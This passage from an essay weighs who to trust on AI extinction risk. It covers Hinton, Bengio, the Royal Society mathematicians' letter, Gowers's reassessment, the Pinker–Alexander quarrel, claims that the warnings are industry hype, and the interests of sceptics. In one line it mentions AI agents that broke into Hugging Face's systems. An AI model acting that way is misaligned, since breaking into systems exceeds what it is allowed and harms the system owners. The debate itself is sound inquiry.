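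Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known candidates. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the work behind deep learning. In 2023, Hinton left Google to warn the public full-time and Bengio turned to activism. Both were eminent long before they took up the subject, so nobody could have recruited them with a student retreat or a first job. They also had good reason not to want to believe that their own invention might destroy humanity.

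The two men did not discover the danger independently, though. By 2023 the argument had been in print for years, and both were watching the same chatbots improve. Anyone who counts their opinions should also count LeCun's, and he says he isn't worried. Their opinions are also better evidence that the risk deserves attention than for any particular probability. Alexander quotes Hinton as giving a chance of between 10% and 50%, a range that would include the estimates of most guests at the February summit.

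Mathematicians joined them in the autumn of 2026. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society had written to its president. He wanted to answer the suspicion that the alarm is company hype, and argued that mathematicians can see for themselves, "independently, and very clearly", that the speed of development is worrying. Terence Tao supports the letter and published the announcement on his blog, but he wasn't eligible to sign because he has collaborated with the AI industry and the signatories wanted to be independent of it. Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, recalls that in 2024 Tao had been optimistic about people and machines working side by side.

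This is good evidence about premise 1. Mathematicians have watched AI overtake them at problems they understand better than anyone, so they can judge this without relying on Yudkowsky. Their training doesn't give them the same insight into what a superhuman AI would want or whether people could stop it. The 42 signers are also colleagues who signed one letter, so their signatures don't represent 42 separate investigations.

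### What Timothy Gowers concluded

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, went further than signing a letter. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), published on 16 October, describes how he came to examine the arguments and what he thought of them so far. Two months earlier, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had received the same medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried to be and wanted more people to think seriously about the question.

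By his own account, he was biased towards not looking into the question, and he had been avoiding it. He usually worried about climate change, and he feared that reading about AI would give him duties he didn't want. He wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. He had once put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater.

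Gowers concluded that his old arguments against the danger were poor. He thinks of a debate as a stack of layers, with the arguments that occur to everybody at the bottom, the standard rejoinders above them, and the answers to those rejoinders above that. Almost all of his own arguments came from the bottom layer, and were the kind that make well-read people roll their eyes. He wants others who dismiss the danger on such grounds to realise that rejoinders exist and that they need to answer them. But he doesn't argue for any particular view of the risk, because he says he is "far too uncertain about it".

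One of the bottom-layer arguments was that an AI would have to have wants before it could want to kill us. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, follows this argument to the obvious reply, which is to define "want". If wanting something means behaving in ways that bring it about, then an AI can want things without having feelings, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems wanted something. The useful questions are then which wants an AI has and what it will do to satisfy them. This definition largely removes the objection to premise 2, but nobody has shown that the wants will be dangerous.

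Believers who have heard an objection many times may dismiss it even when their usual answer is weak, so a sceptic needs to read the answer and not just learn that there is one.

Gowers's arguments are not independent of Yudkowsky and Soares's. He says that his essay repeats many of their points, and he claims no originality for any of it. A fellow mathematician who had moved into AI safety gave him their book at a conference dinner. He read it within 24 hours and found it better than reviews had led him to expect. If the book contains a subtle mistake, he could have adopted it.

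Gowers's judgement looks more independent than his reading. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, and at the end he still took the danger much less seriously than Yudkowsky did. The recording never appeared. Gowers blames some trouble with the sound and, more importantly, his having offered little beyond arguments that didn't interest Yudkowsky, though plenty of listeners with the same doubts might have liked to hear the replies. In Trammell's terms, Gowers had dropped out at an early round, and he came back after a friend's request and the summer's accident. He is therefore a bit like a referee checking someone else's proof, who adds less than a second proof would but a good deal more than someone who has only heard that the proof is correct.

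### How Pinker and Alexander explain each other

The best-known argument of that autumn contained a lot of amateur psychology. On 20 September Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In a second post he accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people are "only scared of AI because we're male" and that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles".

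In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and said he had never called Alexander names and admired him immensely. He stood by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", but said that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person, and that Alexander was taking it personally. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since Pinker could have shared other people's insults on social media without writing any himself.

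Pinker attributes the community's beliefs to "a bad epistemic habit". In a 2023 passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he wrote that people who discuss AI as an existential threat share this habit with parts of the rationalist and EA communities. He said they begin with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". By November 2026 he was calling Alexander's estimates of the risk "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026).

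The complaint about chains of premises is a fair one, because anyone can judge each premise without knowing anything about rationalists. The "moods" complaint is harder to check. It is probably true of many people's numbers, including very low ones, and Pinker could make it about any estimate he disliked.

Alexander attributes Pinker's scepticism to pride. In his October letter, he lists Pinker's failed predictions. According to Alexander, Pinker had doubted since 2019, the year of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Chatbots soon solved such puzzles easily. Alexander writes that holding to a position can be admirable, but that by now Pinker is "just being stubborn".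 He also calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

This is a debunking argument too, since it implies that Pinker would have kept doubting AI progress whatever the models did. Unlike most such arguments, it is backed by a track record, which is a good reason to discount Pinker's next forecast about what AI can't do, but not his doubts about the later premises.

Others on Alexander's side have blamed ignorance instead. After Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", a commenter under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* suggested that Pinker hadn't read about instrumental convergence. That would explain the remark, because Bostrom's argument doesn't require a lust for domination, only an agent that finds resources useful. But Pinker's other objections don't depend on this mistake.

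Alexander once gave better advice to readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI. He told them to stop asking whether to respect Pinker and to treat him as "a black box" that produces ideas for them to evaluate. Pablo Stafforini included the advice in *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations. Robbins, writing in the voice of Ayn Rand, thinks the two men already agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They still disagree about what sort of thing AI is, and neither man's vanity has any bearing on that question.

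### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

Many critics in 2026 traced the belief to the AI companies' interests. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the industry's favourite statistic has no data behind it and distracts people from what is really going on. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suspects that companies want regulations that they can afford to comply with and new competitors can't. Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, says that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors.

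Alexander thinks this is one of the rare disputes about AI that anyone can settle, and that all the plot theories are plainly false. He argues that experts without company backing are just as worried, citing Hinton, Bengio and the worried academics in Katja Grace's latest survey. He also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

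He next argues that Dario Amodei's call in 2026 to slow down is an old idea of Amodei's, not something Anthropic's marketing staff thought up. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, he told an 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped the companies could cooperate and avoid an arms race. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money.

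Alexander also says such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells the public its product may kill them invites rules it can't control, and possibly a ban.

All this is a convincing case against the theory that executives invented the danger, but a weaker one against the milder theory that people who sincerely fear AI also favour the remedies that suit them. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and the bootleggers profited however sincere the Baptists were. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes a similar position. He notes that the alarm returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public, but grants that the concern is much older and helped motivate many of the laboratories' founders.

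Alexander's evidence that the fear didn't begin with the companies is also awkward for his own community, because it shows how much of the fear began with rationalists and their friends. Amodei was talking to Yudkowsky, among others, in 2013. Paul Christiano, whom Alexander counts among those who left a company and kept warning, has long been one of the community's leading researchers. In her talk *Will AI end everything*, Grace recalls that on her first day in America, in 2008, Anna Salamon, later of CFAR, told her she should drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* similarly observes that rationalists, longtermists and effective altruists are everywhere among both the people building AI and those warning about it.

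Hinton's testimony is good evidence against the plot theory and fairly good evidence against the groupthink theory. Christiano's and Kokotajlo's testimony is good evidence only against the plot theory. The answers from academics in Grace's survey mostly count against both theories, since the academics didn't choose who surveyed them.

### What do the sceptics stand to gain?

The people who say the danger is small have interests too. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Ng funds AI start-ups, and he complains partly that large companies have lobbied governments to burden their competitors, including developers who release their models openly. Barnett and colleagues have a company to defend, and also a reputation, since critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

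Some of the scepticism after Coxon's resignation was organised politics. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, analyses more than 10,000 posts on X. Johnston has a side in the dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies. With the help of AI tools, he found the posts by keyword search and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third attacked METR. All nine spiked immediately after the resignation.

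Johnston traced much of the traffic to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the industry, the White House and political operatives. They included two industry-linked advocacy groups (Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action) and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of this advocacy. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax.

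The ties are a good reason to distrust these accounts when they describe the community as a paid influence campaign. The spike is weaker evidence of coordination, because Coxon's thread had 173 million views and people who had always disliked effective altruism would have posted plenty that week without prompting. A search for posts *praising* safety advocates would probably have found a spike too. Johnston concedes that such arguments existed long before, that some of the heaviest posters have no known link to the industry, and that groups warning about AI are well funded and also deserve scepticism.

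The worked example applies to people who dismiss the danger as it did to the believers. A lobbyist whose employer loses money if governments regulate AI will almost always call the danger imaginary, whether or not it is real, so hearing this from a lobbyist shouldn't change an estimate of the risk. Marcus's view is more informative because he has argued for years with both the companies and the people who fear extinction, and he defended Coxon's record while rejecting his forecast.

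Sceptics can also share a belief for reasons unrelated to money. *Facing AI extinction (2023)* is by an AI researcher who heard the arguments for danger early on but assumed that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. By 2012 AI had been through several waves of hype that came to nothing, and many researchers still play down the idea of machines taking control. But researchers who avoid discussing superhuman machines out of embarrassment could still be right that such machines pose no threat.
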